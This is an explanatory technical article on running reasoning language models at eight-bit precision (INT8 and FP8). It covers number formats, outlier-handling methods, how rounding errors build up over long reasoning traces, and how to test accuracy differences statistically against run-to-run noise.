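# Eight-bit inference (INT8 and FP8) and the behaviour of reasoning models

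## Eight-bit number formats and reasoning models

Eight-bit inference means running a trained language model on 8-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit numbers that usually serve as its reference. It is a form of quantization, which means moving to a format with fewer bits, whether to store a model's numbers or to compute with them. Quantization saves memory and time but reduces precision. An 8-bit code has 256 possible patterns, compared with 65,536 for a 16-bit code, so each of the billions of numbers in a model must be rounded to the nearest value the smaller format can hold. Reasoning models, which write out thousands of words of working before they answer, are a demanding case because they repeat the rounded arithmetic for every word and build each step on the ones before.

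### Why fewer bytes mean faster output

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, split the work into two phases. In prefill, the model takes in the whole prompt at once, and the processor does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. In decode, each step produces a single token, and the processor has to fetch the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) again for each token. Decode is therefore memory-bound, meaning that the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

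Besides the weights, the processor has to fetch the KV cache, which stores intermediate numbers called keys and values for every earlier token. The model uses them to process each new token in the context of the earlier ones, and the cache grows with each token. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on GPU memory, reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs 670 GB for weights and another 1 GB of KV cache for each user at a context of 32,000 tokens. R1 has about 671 billion weights, so the 670 GB figure already assumes one byte per weight, and 16-bit weights would take twice as much memory. At long context, the cache can be about as large as the weights or larger, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

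The usual estimate of the time per token is then

time ≈ (W + K) / B

where W is the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of the KV cache, and B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second. Halving W and K halves the estimate, which is most of the attraction of 8 bits.

Real chips fall short of their peak memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports timings for three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, run at 16 bits with one user at a time. NVIDIA's L4, a GPU with slow memory, reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. When memory is not the only limit on a chip's speed, halving the memory traffic saves less than half the time.

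Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues, in *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, timed the cache's share separately, running Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. With a 16-bit cache, each token took 6.44 milliseconds plus 4.37 for every 100,000 tokens of context. With an 8-bit cache, it took 6.58 milliseconds plus 2.37. The part that depends on context fell to 54% of its 16-bit value, close to the ideal half, but the fixed part rose by 0.14 milliseconds, so the 8-bit cache is faster only beyond about 7,000 tokens of context. With eight requests running at once, each of roughly 20,000 tokens in and 2,000 out, the 8-bit cache raised total output per second by 14.9%. Their software also used the chip better than the 27% figure would suggest, since reading some 15 GB of weights in 6.44 milliseconds takes about 70% of the H100's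 peak memory bandwidth.

### BF16, INT8 and FP8

The usual reference format is BF16, which is 16-bit floating point. A floating-point number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its power of two, and mantissa bits that place it between that power and the next. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, which give it the range of standard 32-bit floating point with less precision.

INT8 is simpler. It consists of whole numbers from −127 to 127, evenly spaced. (The code has room for −128 as well, but some quantizers leave it out to keep the range symmetric.)

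*FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. Its positive values run from 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, to 448. Over most of that range it has eight values per power of two, so the gaps widen as the numbers grow. Neighbouring values are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, and 32 apart above 256. E5M2 has one more exponent bit and one fewer mantissa bit, which extends its range to 57,344 but makes it less precise. The paper recommends E5M2 for gradients, which are used to correct a model's weights during training. In work on inference, "FP8" usually means E4M3.

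Neither grid fits a model's numbers as they come, so a quantizer first divides them by a scale. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *INT v.s. FP*, give a rule that covers both formats. For a group of numbers x that share one scale s,

x̂ = s · nearest(x / s), with s = max|x| / Q

Here Q is the largest value in the format (127 for INT8, 448 for E4M3), "nearest" rounds to the closest value on the grid, and x̂ is the number the model computes with. The division puts the largest member of the group at the top of the grid, so one very large number, an outlier, sets the scale for the whole group.

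A group of values might contain both 0.03 and 60. In INT8, the scale is 60/127, or about 0.47. INT8 can represent only whole multiples of the scale, so 0.03 rounds to zero. In E4M3, the scale is 60/448, or about 0.134. Dividing 0.03 by this scale gives 0.224, which rounds to 0.21875, the nearest E4M3 value. Multiplying back gives 0.0293, an error of about 2%.

If a group's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, INT8 can represent a value every 0.008 and rounds 0.9 to 0.898. E4M3's values are about 0.07 apart near the top of the range, so it rounds 0.9 to 0.929. Over the whole group, the typical (root-mean-square) error of E4M3 is more than six times that of INT8.

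Which format is better depends on how uneven the numbers in a group sharing one scale are, and that depends partly on the group's size. The choice of group is called the scale's granularity. A quantizer can use one scale for a whole tensor (an array of numbers), one for each channel (a row or column of a weight matrix), one for each token's activations, or one for each block of, say, 32 or 128 neighbouring numbers. With smaller groups, an outlier affects fewer numbers, but there are more scales to store and apply.

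Chen and colleagues measure the unevenness of a group of values by its crest factor, the largest magnitude divided by the group's root-mean-square. In their theory, which assumes bell-shaped data and scales restricted to powers of two, E4M3's three mantissa bits limit its signal-to-noise ratio to about 32 decibels however even the group is, while INT8's ratio keeps rising as the crest factor falls. The two ratios are equal at a crest factor of 7.55, below which INT8's is higher.

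They then captured weights, activations and gradients from Llama-3.1-8B. With blocks of 32, three-quarters of the tensors had a crest factor below 2.96, where INT8 is clearly more accurate than FP8. With one scale per channel, the median was 6.2, still below the crossover, so INT8 should be more accurate for at least half of the tensors. They conclude from the upper quartile of 11.97 that floating point is more accurate in most cases at this granularity. A safer conclusion is that, with coarse scales, INT8 is less accurate for a large minority of very uneven tensors, the worst of which had a crest factor of 60.

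Tensors with outliers can seriously degrade a model rounded to INT8. Micikevicius and colleagues rounded a GPT-3-style model of 6.7 billion weights to eight bits, using one scale per channel for the weights and one per tensor for the activations. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.51 at 16 bits, 8.41 in E4M3 and 10.29 in INT8. This result applies to coarse scales, and methods for handling outliers have since narrowed the gap.

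### Weights, activations and KV cache

The names INT8 and FP8 specify a number format, but not whether it applies to a model's weights, activations or KV cache. The weights stay fixed after training, so a developer can round them once and take time to check the result. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each input, so they have to be rounded while the model runs, on inputs that nobody has seen yet. When both weights and activations are in 8 bits, the chip can do its multiplications in 8 bits too, and recent NVIDIA GPUs perform twice as many operations per second in FP8 as in BF16. The KV cache keeps the rounded keys and values in memory, and the model reads them again when it processes later tokens.

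A common shorthand gives the bit widths of the weights (W), activations (A) and KV cache (KV). W8A8KV8 means that all three are 8-bit, and W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), an early systematic study of quantized reasoning models, tested rounding the weights alone, the KV cache alone, and all three together. Its 8-bit setting for the whole model is W8A8KV8.

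Serving software lets users set the cache's precision separately from the model's. According to vLLM's documentation, *Quantized KV Cache*, a BF16 model can run with an FP8 cache and an FP8 model with a BF16 one. Kübler and colleagues tested each of their reasoning models in all four combinations of model and cache precision. The term "FP8 cache" can also cover different computations. With FlashAttention 3, a common attention routine, vLLM also rounds the queries (the third ingredient of attention, beside keys and values) and does the attention arithmetic in FP8, whereas Liu and colleagues left the queries unrounded.

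Scales also vary. An operator can choose them by calibration, which means running sample text through the model and recording how large its numbers get. Without calibration, vLLM sets every cache scale to 1.0, which is the same as not scaling. E4M3 can often work this way because of its wide range. With a scale of 1, the 0.03 and 60 from the example come out exactly as they did before. INT8 would not work, because 0.03 would again become zero, as would every other number smaller than 0.5 in magnitude.

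Post-training quantization rounds a finished model's numbers without training it further. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Micikevicius and colleagues observed that INT8 inference needs post-training quantization and sometimes quantization-aware training. They argued that training in FP8 from the start is simpler because training and inference then use the same data types. Liu and colleagues used only post-training quantization, so their results concern models whose weights had not been adapted to rounding.

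### Why reasoning models looked vulnerable

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its final answer. Developers make such models mainly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reaching correct answers, or distillation, which trains the model on traces written by a stronger model. DeepSeek, for example, made its R1-Distill models from 800,000 samples of R1's output. Liu and colleagues tested both kinds, with QwQ-32B as the example of reinforcement learning.

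Reasoning traces are long, and their length varies with the task and the settings. In DeepSeek's report on a recent model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising an adjustable effort setting from 25 to 100 increased the average response from 4,600 tokens to 11,400 on a mathematics contest (AIME 2026), and from 29,100 to 86,100 on the much harder MathArena Apex problems. Accuracy on Apex also rose, from 25.3% to 65.6%. Liu and colleagues, working with older models, stopped generation at 32,768 tokens.

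Eight-bit inference raises concern for reasoning models because rounding errors might accumulate over long reasoning traces. Rounding slightly shifts the model's probabilities for the next token. The model usually produces the same token anyway, but when it produces a different one, all its later reasoning builds on that token. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changed one token in 10,000. A 100-token answer would have a 99% chance of being unchanged, while a 30,000-token trace would contain about three changes on average. An 8-bit KV cache is a second way for errors to accumulate, since each new token depends on rounded keys and values stored for the earlier ones.

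This argument is plausible, but a changed token is not necessarily a mistake. Many are synonyms or lead to the same result by another route. A model that checks its own work also has a chance to recover from mistakes, unlike a model that answers at once.

Another worry was that quantization might lengthen reasoning traces by adding hesitation or repetition. A trace 15% longer would cancel out the 14.9% gain in throughput that Kübler and colleagues measured.

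Most of the evidence on these points comes from five benchmarks:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, sets hard contest problems for secondary-school students, 30 a year, each with a whole-number answer. Liu and colleagues pool four years of it as AIME-120.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems that range from easy to hard.
- GSM8K consists of primary-school word problems in arithmetic.
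- GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems and grades the model's code by running it against tests.

Some of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores 100% on AIME 2026 at its highest effort, and a perfect score can hide a small loss of ability.

### Eight-bit serving in 2026

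Some of the largest open models are now released in 8-bit form, rather than converted by users afterwards. DeepSeek tags its release page for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, as "8-bit precision" and "fp8". NVIDIA's software catalogue lists the model more precisely as "FP8 Mixed", with the experts in FP4 and the other parameters in FP8. Experts are the blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, only a few of which run for any one token. They hold most of the weights, so a model labelled 8-bit can have most of its weights at 4 bits.

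According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company used quantization-aware training late in training to adapt the model's experts to FP4. Its existing FP8 training framework converts the FP4 values to FP8 for arithmetic, which is lossless because FP8 has a wider range and a finer mantissa. The KV cache is in FP8, except for the dimensions that encode a token's position, which stay in BF16. The developer of such a model adapted and released the low-precision version itself, so comparing it with a 16-bit "original" makes less sense than it does for a model that somebody rounded later.

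vLLM's published commands for running both DeepSeek-V4 models set the KV cache to FP8. At a context of one million tokens, the larger model's cache would take 9.62 GiB per sequence in BF16, and the mixture of FP8 and FP4 that vLLM uses in practice roughly halves that. Kübler and colleagues consider an FP8 cache ready to be "the default starting point" for many long-context deployments, with exceptions that include models whose accuracy drops persistently without calibration.

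None of this measures how much traffic runs at 8 bits, and companies that offer closed models rarely publish the precision they serve them at. The most compressed open models already store some of their data in fewer than 8 bits. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from September 2026, DeepSeek put the main KV cache into FP4, again with quantization-aware training, but kept the separate cache for the most recent tokens in FP8 because it was too sensitive to rounding.

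## How rounding errors arise and spread through a long answer

In language models, the outliers that widen the range of a shared scale occur mainly in the activations. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes activation outliers about 100 times larger than most other values. When one INT8 scale covers both the outliers and the ordinary values, the ordinary values can use only two or three of the 256 levels.

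A layer multiplies a table of activations X, with one row per token and one column per channel, by a weight matrix W. Xiao and colleagues found that the outliers in X stay in the same few channels for every token. Giving each activation channel its own scale should therefore solve the problem, and it did in simulation. OPT-66B, an older open model from Meta, averaged 69.5% on four language tasks at 16 bits and 69.4% with INT8 activations scaled by channel. With one scale per token, it averaged 32.9%.

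Fast 8-bit hardware cannot use per-channel activation scales, however. Each output is a sum over channels,

Y[t, j] = Σᵢ X[t, i] · W[i, j]

where t is the token, i the input channel and j the output channel. A scale that depends only on t or j is the same for every term, so the chip can add up the 8-bit products and apply the scale once at the end. A scale that depends on i changes from term to term, and the chip would have to apply it inside the sum.

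Developers can't just delete the outliers either. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that in models with around 6.7 billion weights, outliers appear in every layer, with some 150,000 per sequence in only six channels. Setting those channels to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%.

*Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (Nazari, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In a 1.3-billion-weight model with standard attention, the researchers found one dominant channel with almost the same value for every token. Removing it from the input to attention raised perplexity by 2,765%, but replacing it with its average raised perplexity by only 7.9%. The channel seems to work mostly as a constant offset that the model depends on but that carries little information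 about any particular token.

### Remedies for outliers

LLM.int8(), a method by Dettmers and colleagues, multiplies outlier channels in 16 bits and the rest in INT8, then adds the two results. The outlier channels are those that contain a value above 6 in magnitude, about 0.1% of the total. In a model with 13 billion weights, perplexity rose from 12.45 at 32 bits to 16.48 in INT8 without the split, but stayed at 12.45 with it. Running two kinds of multiplication takes the chip longer, and the method can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion weights.

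SmoothQuant keeps everything in INT8 and moves part of the difficulty into the weights, which are more even to begin with. It divides each activation channel by a number and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same number:

Y = (X diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) W)

Here diag(s) is a matrix with the smoothing factors s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Before rounding, the two changes cancel exactly. The factor for channel i is

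sᵢ = max|Xᵢ|^α / max|Wᵢ|^(1−α)

where α sets how much of the difficulty moves. Xiao and colleagues used 0.5 for most models. Suppose an outlier channel has activations of up to 64 and weights of up to 1, while its neighbours have a maximum of 1 for both. The outlier channel's factor is then 8, which brings its largest activation down to 8 and its largest weight up to 8. The neighbours stay as they were. Both tables are now somewhat uneven, but INT8 can cope with a ratio of 8 much better than with one of 64.

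Rotation spreads an outlier over all the channels. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix Q, which is one whose transpose undoes it, and multiply the weights by that transpose:

Y = (XQ)(QᵀW), because QQᵀ = I

Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the activations with Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. With four channels, this turns the activations (100, 1, 1, 1) into (51.5, 49.5, 49.5, 49.5). With 4,096 channels, an outlier of 100 would add or subtract only about 1.6 in each channel. Most of the rotation can be merged into the weights in advance, but some has to happen while the model runs. They designed the method for 4 bits, and report that it quantizes Llama-2 models to 8 bits without loss, using plain rounding and no calibration data.

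Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlatQuant*, learn the transformation instead. For each layer, they look for an invertible matrix P that minimizes the error left after rounding:

‖XW − round(XP) · round(P⁻¹W)‖²

Their reason is that per-channel scaling makes the weights less even, and a fixed rotation doesn't adapt to differences between layers. A full matrix for 8,192 channels would have 67 million entries, so they build P from two smaller matrices, 64 by 64 and 128 by 128, and fit it on about 128 sample sentences.

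Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models using SmoothQuant, QuaRot and FlatQuant, which largely reduce the problem of outliers. Their 8-bit results may therefore not hold for plain INT8 rounding.

### Fixed errors and repeated errors

Some error remains after any of these remedies, and how it behaves over a long answer depends on what the operator rounded. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes rounded weights as "a single fixed perturbation". The quantized model differs slightly from the original, but it is the same at token 30,000 as at token 1. Rounding activations adds a new error at each token, and the error depends on the input.

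Within one token's computation, errors pass from layer to layer because each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input. If every layer's error pointed the same way, the total error would grow in proportion to the number of layers. If the directions were random, it would grow with the square root of that number, so 22 layers would multiply a single layer's error by about 4.7 rather than 22. Sun and colleagues measured the error in LLaMA-3-8B and found that it rose through the layers but much less clearly along the input text. The largest errors were at the first few tokens, where neither per-channel scaling nor rotation helped.

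Mixture-of-experts models are also vulnerable to errors in the router, a small component that picks the experts for each token. A tiny error can change which expert it picks, so that a different set of weights processes the token. *FP8-RL* (2026), a paper on low-precision reinforcement learning, measured the KL divergence between an FP8 copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base that generated text and a BF16 copy in training. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. With the router in FP8, the divergence was about 0.004 early in training. It was lower with the router in BF16, and using 32 bits reduced it only slightly more.

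The KV cache also lets errors pass between tokens. The model rounds each entry only once, so reading it back later adds no new error. However, attention computed from rounded entries is slightly off, and the next layer uses that output to compute the current token's keys and values, which are therefore slightly wrong even before the model rounds them. Some of this error should cancel, since attention takes a weighted average of the stored values and independent errors tend to average out. Errors in the keys are more dangerous because they change the weights.

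Verma blames this kind of build-up for Qwen3-14B's failure with an FP8 cache. The model's mean KL divergence from the unquantized version was 7.61 per token, and about 40% of its tokens differed. For Qwen3-32B with INT8 weights and activations, Verma reports a KL divergence of 0.0055, measured on the last token only.

Gradual build-up of rounding errors is an unlikely cause of a figure as high as 7.61, and a fault in the software or the measurement seems more likely. The figure would mean that the unquantized model's tokens were typically some 2,000 times less probable under the quantized model, and the prompts were only about 700 tokens long. Verma also measured 6.86 for a model with 4-bit AWQ weights, although Liu and colleagues found AWQ nearly lossless at that width. FP8 attention does have faults, including trouble with large key biases and imprecise summation, but this result comes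 from one setup and is weak evidence about FP8 caches in general.

### How KVarN measures build-up in the cache

Tests of KV-cache quantization often process a long text in one pass and round its keys and values afterwards, so the rounding errors cannot affect later entries. *KVarN* (Muller, Bich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "pseudo-decode" test in which they can. The model processes an existing text in blocks, its keys and values are rounded after each block, and all later blocks are computed from the rounded cache. The quantized and unquantized models receive the same text, so any difference between them comes only from rounding.

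In this test on Qwen3-4B, the error in the attention layers' output grew with context length. It grew faster with KIVI, an established method, than with the paper's own method, KVarN, which combines a Hadamard rotation with scales for both channels and tokens. The paper plots this growth but gives exact figures only for benchmark scores.

Muller and colleagues traced the worst errors to keys whose magnitude had changed. Attention multiplies a query with each key to get a score, so if rounding makes a key 10% too large, its score with every later query is also 10% too large in magnitude. Correcting the largest 5% of errors brought the model's output closer to the original than correcting the other 95%.

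All the methods in this comparison used very low precision, with 2-bit caches for KVarN and KIVI and 2 to 4 bits for the others. Over three runs of AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B averaged 61.1% with a 16-bit cache, 55.5% with KIVI and 60.0% with KVarN. KIVI's score had a standard deviation of 6.9 points across runs, so its loss could be noise. On MATH-500, the model scored 82.6% with the 16-bit cache, 77.8% with KIVI and 79.2% with KVarN, with much smaller variation.

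Muller and colleagues found that errors build up at 2 bits, but they did not test an 8-bit cache. A 2-bit integer format divides its range into 3 steps and an 8-bit one into 255, so the 8-bit steps are 85 times finer. The build-up could therefore be negligible at 8 bits.

### Memory that the model rounds at every step

Some newer models have a kind of memory that is more exposed to repeated rounding. They replace many of their attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a state of fixed size and update it after each token. If the state is in 8 bits, the model has to round the whole of it again every time. Nazari and colleagues describe the error E after token t, in simplified form, as

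Eₜ = α · Eₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where ε is the new rounding error and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that survives each update. If α is below 1, old errors fade, and the total can never exceed ε/(1 − α), taking ε as the largest single error. With α at 0.99, that is 100 times one rounding error, however long the answer. With α at 1 there is no such limit.

Nazari and colleagues also found that errors from ordinary rounding tend to reinforce one another from step to step. They therefore used stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random but favours the nearer value, so that errors cancel on average. They compared an 8-bit integer state with a 32-bit one in three models. The table gives accuracy on 60 AIME problems, averaged over 32 answers to each.

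| Model | 16-bit weights and activations, 32-bit state | 8-bit weights and activations, 32-bit state | 16-bit weights and activations, 8-bit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 82.3% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 51.2% | 50.9% | 48.4% |
| Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B | 63.6% | 62.3% | 62.6% |

In two of the three models, rounding the state lowered scores by 2.8 points, while rounding the weights and activations lowered them by 0.3 or less. Kimi-Linear did not show this pattern, although random variation alone could move each of these scores by about a point. On GSM8K, where answers are much shorter, the 8-bit state lowered scores by at most 0.3 points. Qwen-3.5 and Nemotron-H lost no points on RULER, a test with 32,000 tokens of input but short answers.

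Nazari and colleagues take this as a sign that long answers are more sensitive to rounding of the state. It is the best evidence here that 8-bit errors can build up, but AIME is also much harder than GSM8K, which could account for part of the gap. The result also concerns recurrent states, which are rounded repeatedly, whereas each entry in a KV cache is rounded only once.

### When an error changes a token

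Numerical errors affect an answer only if they change which tokens the model writes. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In greedy decoding, the model picks the token with the highest score.

Small rounding errors change which token the model writes when the top two candidates were already nearly tied. Suppose rounding raises the runner-up's logit by 0.2 relative to the leader's. This reverses a lead of 0.1 (probabilities of about 52% and 48% between the two candidates), so the model writes a different token, but it only reduces a lead of 4 (about 98% and 2%) to 3.8.

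Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, state the general condition. Let z(a) be the leader's logit, z(b) a competitor's, and Δz the change that rounding makes to each. The leader loses its place exactly when, for some competitor b,

Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

An error that moves all the logits up or down together has no effect.

They tested this by running the same models in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, which has more mantissa bits and fewer exponent bits. With TinyLlama-1.1B on 100 GSM8K problems, 59 outputs differed between the formats. Where those outputs split, the top token's average lead over the second was 0.039, compared with 5.7 at matched points in the outputs that agreed. The errors inside the model were about the same size in both groups, so the smaller lead explains why some outputs split. Exact agreement was 10 to 15 percentage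 points lower for reasoning models than for ordinary models of the same size, and reasoning models had more near-ties between tokens.

Eight-bit errors are larger, so they can change which token ranks first even when the gap between the top two is wider. E4M3 has four fewer mantissa bits than BF16, which makes its steps 16 times coarser. Eight-bit errors also arise in more of the model. Recomputing the last layer in 32 bits when the top two tokens were nearly tied raised exact agreement between BF16 and FP16 by 22 percentage points, but raised agreement between BF16 and a fully FP8 model by only 1 point. The FP8 computation had already drifted too far before the last layer for a correction there to help much.

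### Why long traces almost always diverge

If each token has a probability p of differing, the chance that n tokens all agree is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each token independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing, a 10,000-token trace has about a 0.005% chance of staying the same, or 1 in 22,000. The first difference would come after about 1,000 tokens on average. Real token changes are not independent, since they cluster where the top candidates have nearly equal probabilities, but a long trace contains so many of these points that the conclusion hardly depends on independence.

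After the first token that differs, the two models are continuing different text, so comparing them token by token no longer measures rounding error. To measure it at later positions, an experimenter has to feed both models the same text, as Muller and colleagues did.

Operators usually run reasoning models with random sampling rather than greedy decoding, so even two 16-bit runs of the same prompt diverge. Rounding to eight bits changes the probability of each possible trace. KL divergence adds up along a sequence, so if Verma's figure of 0.0055 held at every position, the total would reach 55 over 10,000 tokens. An observer who knew both models' probabilities could then almost always tell from the text alone whether the 8-bit or the 16-bit model had written it, even if both models solved the same share of problems.

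Numerical theory thus predicts that traces will diverge, but not whether the new ones will be worse. Du and colleagues tested a much smaller change of precision than a move to eight bits, switching Qwen2.5-3B from BF16 to FP16. Of 100 GSM8K problems, the model solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so accuracy barely changed. On a set of programming problems, the two versions produced identical text only 26% of the time, but their code passed or failed alike on 97.6% of problems. FP8 and INT8 errors are larger, and their effects may not be as evenly balanced.

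### Compounding or self-correction

Liu and colleagues expected rounding errors to accumulate over a long trace, but a model that checks its work might catch most of them. If errors accumulate, rounding adds a small probability q per token of a mistake that ruins the answer, and about e^(−qn) of otherwise correct n-token answers stay correct. With q at one in a million, rounding would ruin about 0.1% of otherwise correct answers at 1,000 tokens and about 3% at 30,000 tokens.

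If the model repairs a fraction r of these mistakes, the exponent shrinks to −q(1 − r)n. With r at 0.9, the 30,000-token trace would lose only 0.3%. The repairs would take extra tokens, so rounding errors might lead to longer traces instead of wrong answers. Self-correction would make old errors in the reasoning fade, as a value of α below 1 does in a recurrent state.

Comparing benchmarks cannot easily separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because harder problems have longer traces and probably more points where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied. The clearest test would compare problems of equal difficulty whose traces differ in length. Experimenters would have to sort the problems by the length of the 16-bit model's traces, since rounding may itself change the length of the 8-bit model's. The 8-bit model's loss of accuracy should grow steadily with length if errors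 compound, and should stay small or level off if the model corrects them.

Switching models partway through an answer would help to show where accuracy is lost. A 16-bit model could finish traces that an 8-bit model had begun, recomputing the KV cache so that only the text carried over. If accuracy still fell as the 8-bit part grew longer, the 8-bit model must have written mistakes that the 16-bit model could not correct. If accuracy recovered fully, any loss in ordinary 8-bit runs would have to come from cache errors or from what the 8-bit model writes later.

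Experimenters could also test whether rounding weakens self-correction itself by planting the same mistake in both models' traces and counting how often each still reached the right answer. It might, since *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that a model with 3-bit weights differed most from its BF16 original at words such as "Wait" and "But", where a model often goes back to check its work.

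## How an effect of precision is told apart from noise

Rounding a model to 8 bits changes some of its answers, but so does running the same 16-bit model a second time. A study that compares two precisions therefore has to show that the answers differ more between precisions than between repeated runs at the same precision.

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-weight model, on the 120 problems in AIME-120. It solved 67 (55.8%) in BF16 and 72 (60.0%) at W8A8KV8 with SmoothQuant. Taken at face value, the 4.2-point gain would suggest that rounding made the model better at mathematics.

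The standard error of a score is roughly how far it would typically move if the test had drawn a different sample of similar problems. For a score p on N problems,

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.558 × 0.442/120) ≈ 4.5 points

The gain is smaller than the standard error of either score. If the scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 6.4 points. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about −8 to +17 points, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The result is compatible with a large gain, no effect or a serious loss.

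Two other methods at the same bit width, QuaRot and FlatQuant, solved 69 and 67 problems. Liu and colleagues base their conclusions about bit widths on whichever method did best. This biases the comparison in favour of 8 bits, because the best of three noisy scores is often high by chance.

### Paired tests on the same problems

The calculation above ignores that both versions of the model attempted the same problems. Each problem is easy for both or hard for both, so much of the luck in the choice of problems cancels out when comparing their scores. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues recommend a test that accounts for this pairing, a version of the one McNemar published in 1947.

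The test discards every problem on which the two versions agree. Let b be the number that only the reference solved, and c the number that only the quantized model solved. If precision makes no difference, each disagreement is a coin toss, so

b ~ Binomial(b + c, ½)

The p-value is the probability that fair coins would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 5%.

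In the AIME example, the totals imply that c − b = 5. If the 8-bit model solved five extra problems and lost none, the two-sided p-value would be 0.06. The p-value would be 0.30 with 10 gained and 5 lost, and 0.42 with 15 gained and 10 lost. So no set of answers with these totals could make the gain significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

Pairing also gives a smaller standard error for the difference. When the two versions are equally accurate, it is

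SE(difference) = √(f/N)

where f is the share of problems on which they disagree. With accuracy near 50% and f at 10%, treating the scores as independent would overstate the standard error by a factor of about 2.2, and could lead a researcher to dismiss a real loss as noise.

The same formula shows how many problems are needed to detect a given loss. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a loss δ when δ is about 2.5 times √(f/N). With f at 10%, detecting a one-point loss takes about 6,200 problems. On AIME-120, with f at 20%, a single run of each version could reliably detect only a loss of about 10 points or more.

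A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that a model is lossless. To support that claim, researchers need to choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and show that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss.

### The reference moves too

Zhang (2026), in *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500 three times in BF16 with greedy decoding, which uses no random sampling. The runs scored 68.4%, 67.0% and 67.6%, and any two of them disagreed on about 47 of the 500 problems.

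If 47 disagreements are split at random, the scores will typically differ by √47, or about 7 problems (1.4 points). Two runs of the same model can easily differ by almost 3 points, and Zhang treats a single-run difference within ±3 points as no evidence either way. One run with an FP8 cache scored 67.0%, the same as the lowest BF16 run.

Zhang attributes the disagreements to batch composition, meaning which requests the server processes together. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms, because the chip rounds as it goes. BF16 values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 256 and then adding another 1 gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Chips usually keep running sums in 32 bits, which makes the discrepancies much smaller but doesn't remove them.

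A GPU routine, or kernel, splits a long sum into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests are batched together. Other people's requests can therefore change the last digits of a model's logits. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small change can alter which one is chosen, and with it the rest of the trace. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab identified this as a primary reason why language-model services appear nondeterministic to users. Special kernels can make outputs bit-for-bit identical for any batch size, though they run somewhat slower.

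Numerical nondeterminism can have a large effect on scores in small benchmarks. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, ran models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Across these settings, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9 points in BF16, or nearly 3 of the 30 problems, and almost zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Reasoning models' output lengths also varied widely between settings.

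### What repeated runs can fix

Running each version several times averages out this noise, along with the deliberate randomness of sampling. With k runs of each version on N problems, the variance of the difference is roughly

Var(difference) ≈ (V + (R₁ + R₂)/k)/N

R₁ and R₂ are the run-to-run variances of the two versions on a typical problem, and V measures how much the true effect of rounding varies between problems. Extra runs shrink only the R terms, so a study with 30 problems and 64 runs can estimate the effect precisely for those problems while the effect on mathematics in general remains uncertain.

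Suppose a model solves each of 60 AIME-120 problems half the time, and each of the rest either always or never. Two single runs of that model would typically differ by 5.5 problems (4.6 percentage points), more than the gap between 67 and 72. Comparing averages of 16 runs instead would reduce the typical difference to 1.1 points.

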